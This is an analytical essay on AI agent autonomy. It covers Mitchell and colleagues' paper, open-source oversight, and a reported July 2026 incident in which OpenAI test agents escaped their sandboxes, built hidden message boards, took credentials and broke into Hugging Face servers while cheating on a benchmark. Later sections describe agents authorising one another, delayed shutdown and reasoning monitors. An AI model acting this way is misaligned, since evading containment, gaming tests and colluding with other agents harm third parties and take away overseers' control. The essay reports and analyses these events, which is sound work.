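Philip Reiner, who interviewed Mitchell for the Institute for Security and Technology, told her he found the idea of AGI without full autonomy "inherently a contradiction", because being capable of full autonomy was "kind of the point". Mitchell stood by the paper's position, but she had already conceded some tension between AGI and safety. She said the goal of AGI is to find solutions that people haven't thought of, whereas making an agent safe means anticipating every solution it might find.

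Reiner's objection confuses what a system can do with what people allow it to do. An AGI might be able to run a company alone while its owners still held the passwords and approved its payments. Mitchell's requirement also seems stricter than necessary, since people can stop an agent from sending any emails without foreseeing every one it might write. The objection becomes serious if a system can get around any limits people set. In that case, the paper's advice to build AGI without full autonomy might be impossible to follow, and the choice would be whether to build it at all.

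### Does open source make oversight easier?

Mitchell said that openness could let people get the benefits and still manage the risks. If the code is public, independent auditors can examine what a system does and devise tests that its makers didn't think of, so nobody has to take a big company's word that it is safe. Reiner joked that this sounded like a good pitch for Hugging Face, and Mitchell replied, "There's a reason I work there." Hugging Face's January post makes a similar case and adds that open development makes it harder for any one company to compromise on privacy for commercial gain.

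Openness helps with the parts of an agent that people wrote, because an auditor can see which functions it has, what it can access and how its sandbox works. Openness helps much less with the LLM. Anyone can test a downloaded model as often as they like, but they can't tell from its files how it will behave. Mitchell herself said that people can't predict well how agents will behave, partly because they don't know enough about what was in the models' training data.

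Open code is also easy to change. Anyone can check which packages the smolagents interpreter allows, but they can also add to the list or run the agent without a sandbox. Once people have their own copies, the original developer has no reliable way to restore the limits they remove or to switch their agents off. Open source therefore makes it easier to inspect an agent before it runs, but harder to enforce a ban on building fully autonomous agents.

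## How did agent builders respond, and what have agents done since?

### Comments on the paper

Some of the longest comments on the paper by Mitchell and colleagues were written by chatbots. On its Hugging Face page, one reader thanked the authors and pasted in an eight-point critique from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese LLM. Another comment contains an even longer critique from Google's Gemini. Someone replied that posting the DeepSeek critique made "exactly the paper's point", because the critique was wrong but sounded like it could be true of a paper, so the reader trusted it enough to publish it.

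The reply is partly right. DeepSeek's critique accuses the paper of comparing agents to nuclear weapons, when the paper used a false missile alarm to argue for human cross-checking. Gemini's critique lists 13 of the paper's 14 values and leaves out trust. But both critiques also contain sound objections. DeepSeek's points out that people who supervise fast systems get tired and make mistakes. Gemini's calls the definition of full autonomy vague, because all software runs within some constraints.

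A different commenter argued that no agent can be truly autonomous, because its decisions always trace back to the people who wrote its code. That may be true, but it doesn't affect the paper's argument, which is about how much control people keep over a running system. Another commenter, who thought the important question was who remains accountable when an AI system acts, asked for real case studies, and the July 2026 intrusion later provided one.

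### Manus and Mitchell's forecast

The makers of Manus, a Chinese agent released weeks after the paper, went against the authors' advice more directly. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human that she had just warned people to think twice before calling a system "fully autonomous" or "general AI", and then Manus's makers called it both.

The label "fully autonomous" is a poor guide to how dangerous Manus was. Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that it seemed to mean Manus could write and execute its own code. The published transcript then has her saying that Manus "operates with insecure environments", but she probably said "within secure environments", because the surrounding sentences are about the protection that sandboxes give. If so, Manus was fully autonomous by the authors' table but wasn't the unconstrained kind of agent that worried her most.

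In May 2025 she expected developers to deploy that kind too. Earlier in the interview she had said that competition makes caution difficult, because a company may want to act responsibly but will lose users to a competitor if it is slow. She preferred to build agents on models trained for specific tasks, since a model that has learned nothing about a domain can't do anything unexpected there. She also warned that agents that each have adequate guardrails "might still combine in problematic ways".

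### Coding agents become ordinary tools

Agents that write and run code are now ordinary tools. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review this work, so the figure does not measure how much code runs without anyone checking it. The earlier figures on how often Claude Code's users turn on full automatic approval are more relevant to that question.

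Tim Dettmers, a professor who had used Claude Code for eight months, argues in a blog post that agents should write more than 90% of all code and text, and that people who don't use them will fall behind. An AI model wrote over 95% of the post from his dictated thoughts. Yet he lists full autonomy under "hype". He says an agent left alone until it reaches a solution usually produces work that isn't good enough, because useful work requires repeated design decisions. He gets better results from short bursts of autonomy with feedback in between.

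Email was one of his failures. If he needs a minute to read a message and 30 seconds to answer it, an agent can save him at most part of the 30 seconds, because he still has to read the message, tell the agent what he wants, and check the draft. He also wouldn't let an agent manage his retirement savings without first telling it how much risk he accepts.

His complaint about quality will weaken as models improve. His other argument should last longer. Computing power is limited, so even if agents could do everything, people would want to decide what the agents do first. This is a practical case for what Mitchell and her co-authors call semi-autonomous agents, and he doesn't appear to want to slow development.

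Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct similarly ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026. It would require Microsoft's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The draft prohibits what OpenAI's agents had done two months earlier, though it doesn't rule out any level of autonomy. Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

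### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran many copies as separate agents, in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the models without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to know what they could do. The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

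During training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal system on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts what followed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and researchers traced it to an improvised message board on which roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

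On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team fixed some of the problems and, as a side effect, wiped the agents' message board. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the agents had built the board or how significant the agents' communication was, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another board.

Roughly 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened mostly between 10 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Others later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models,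 datasets or apps on its platform.

The agents were looking for test answers. OpenAI's benchmark, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. But some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the answer, and their written reasoning shows that they continued for this reason. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

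### How the two companies responded

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July, after another alert, and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

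Hugging Face closed the openings the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It also used AI agents in its defence, to go through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

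This is good evidence for the company's long-standing argument that defenders need open models. Three months earlier, in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Mitchell, Jernite and Clem Delangue had argued for openness in security and that the system around a model matters more than the model. But attackers can download open models too, and OpenAI expects such models to match the abilities of its agents soon.

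Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences. Other AI executives wanted more information too. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date.

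OpenAI published the report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own the same day after spending six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They investigated how the agents behaved but did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated itself. Delangue therefore got a good deal of transparency, but much of it came from OpenAI itself.

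OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the main model involved, paused some training and began building more isolated sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants other automated systems to control the agents by shutting them down without waiting for a person.

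### Was autonomy to blame, or OpenAI?

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the intrusion the first cyberattack that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed". She wrote that people in the industry had long expected something like it, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it. Mollick considers the intrusion the most important evidence that people no longer always decide what work AI does. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

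Nguyen and colleagues think this way of talking helps OpenAI. If investigators ask why the agents misbehaved, they may treat the incident as a strange new problem that nobody could have foreseen. They should instead ask who loosened the rules, who saw the warnings and who let the tests continue. Which questions they ask matters in practice, because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

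The dates strongly support them. OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and it restarted the tests days before the break-in. It also had automated monitoring of its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August, after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

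However, Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled". OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain them, even after repairs in early July. The evidence shows that people could have stopped the agents by ending the tests, but not that OpenAI knew how to keep them inside its limits while the tests ran.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, is more sceptical and objects to calling what the agents did "hacking". He thinks that OpenAI simply hadn't restricted them properly and that journalists repeated the industry's advertising. AI companies do gain from making their models look powerful, but Hugging Face had no such reason to exaggerate a break-in to its own servers, and it described an attack by autonomous agents before OpenAI admitted any involvement. Higgins also writes that the agents were coordinating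 as instructed, whereas OpenAI says they were supposed to work separately and found their own way to communicate.

Fernández-Macías (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* that the agents were obeying people, not rebelling as others believe. In his view, they had no goals of their own and broke out only to complete the tasks people had given them, so responsibility stays with whoever set those tasks. This explanation fits the agents' intense focus on test answers, but it fits less well with agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group.

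In one episode, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Because no person had approved anything, this is hard to describe as obedience to people. Some other agents refused to take part, calling the activity unethical, so the result was not inevitable even without supervision.

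People may disagree more about the word "rogue" than about the facts. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University accepts the word "in some sense" and compares the agents to a program that damages a user's files before the user can stop it, a comparison that requires no claim about intentions. Live Science takes a sensible middle position, that the models acted with considerable autonomy and that OpenAI's security measures failed to keep them inside the experiment.

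The most useful evidence on the dispute comes from a test that OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and a reduction of that size still wouldn't eliminate the behavior. But the result suggests that OpenAI's choices greatly affected what equally capable models did.

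Mitchell's forecast was close, except that OpenAI was testing its agents rather than deploying them, and it had set constraints, though they failed. Her warning about agents combining was more accurate, because the message board let agents pool discoveries they might not have made alone.

### Can people still rely on sandboxes?

Two researchers criticized OpenAI's sandbox in interviews with Scientific American. Saxe said the company should probably have found a way to "air gap" the tests, leaving them no network connection to the outside world, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the set-up. Casper said it appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. A month later, OpenAI in effect replied that it had tested the sandbox, but that the agents combined previously unknown flaws.

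Both can be right. A test can show that a sandbox resists the attacks people tried, but OpenAI's agents were unusually good at finding new ones. An air gap would remove many opportunities for such attacks, but it would also limit what agents can do. OpenAI had left a limited connection so that the agents could install software, and most agents that people want to use need access to email, the web or a company's files.

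In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for basing its precautions on a judgement it made at the start of the test, because a long task can create new risks as it goes on. He says that whenever an agent gains a new ability, someone should reassess which tools it can use and whether it should continue. By that standard, the first unexpected internet access in May should have led to a review of the whole run.

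Sandboxes are still useful for ordinary users despite the incident. OpenAI's agents were among the most capable in the world, and hundreds of them used very large amounts of computing on problems they couldn't solve. A person who runs one small coding agent in a container with no passwords inside faces a much lower risk. As cheaper models improve, that person will have more reason to withhold access the agent doesn't need, limit how long it can run and watch for signs that it is doing something other than its task.
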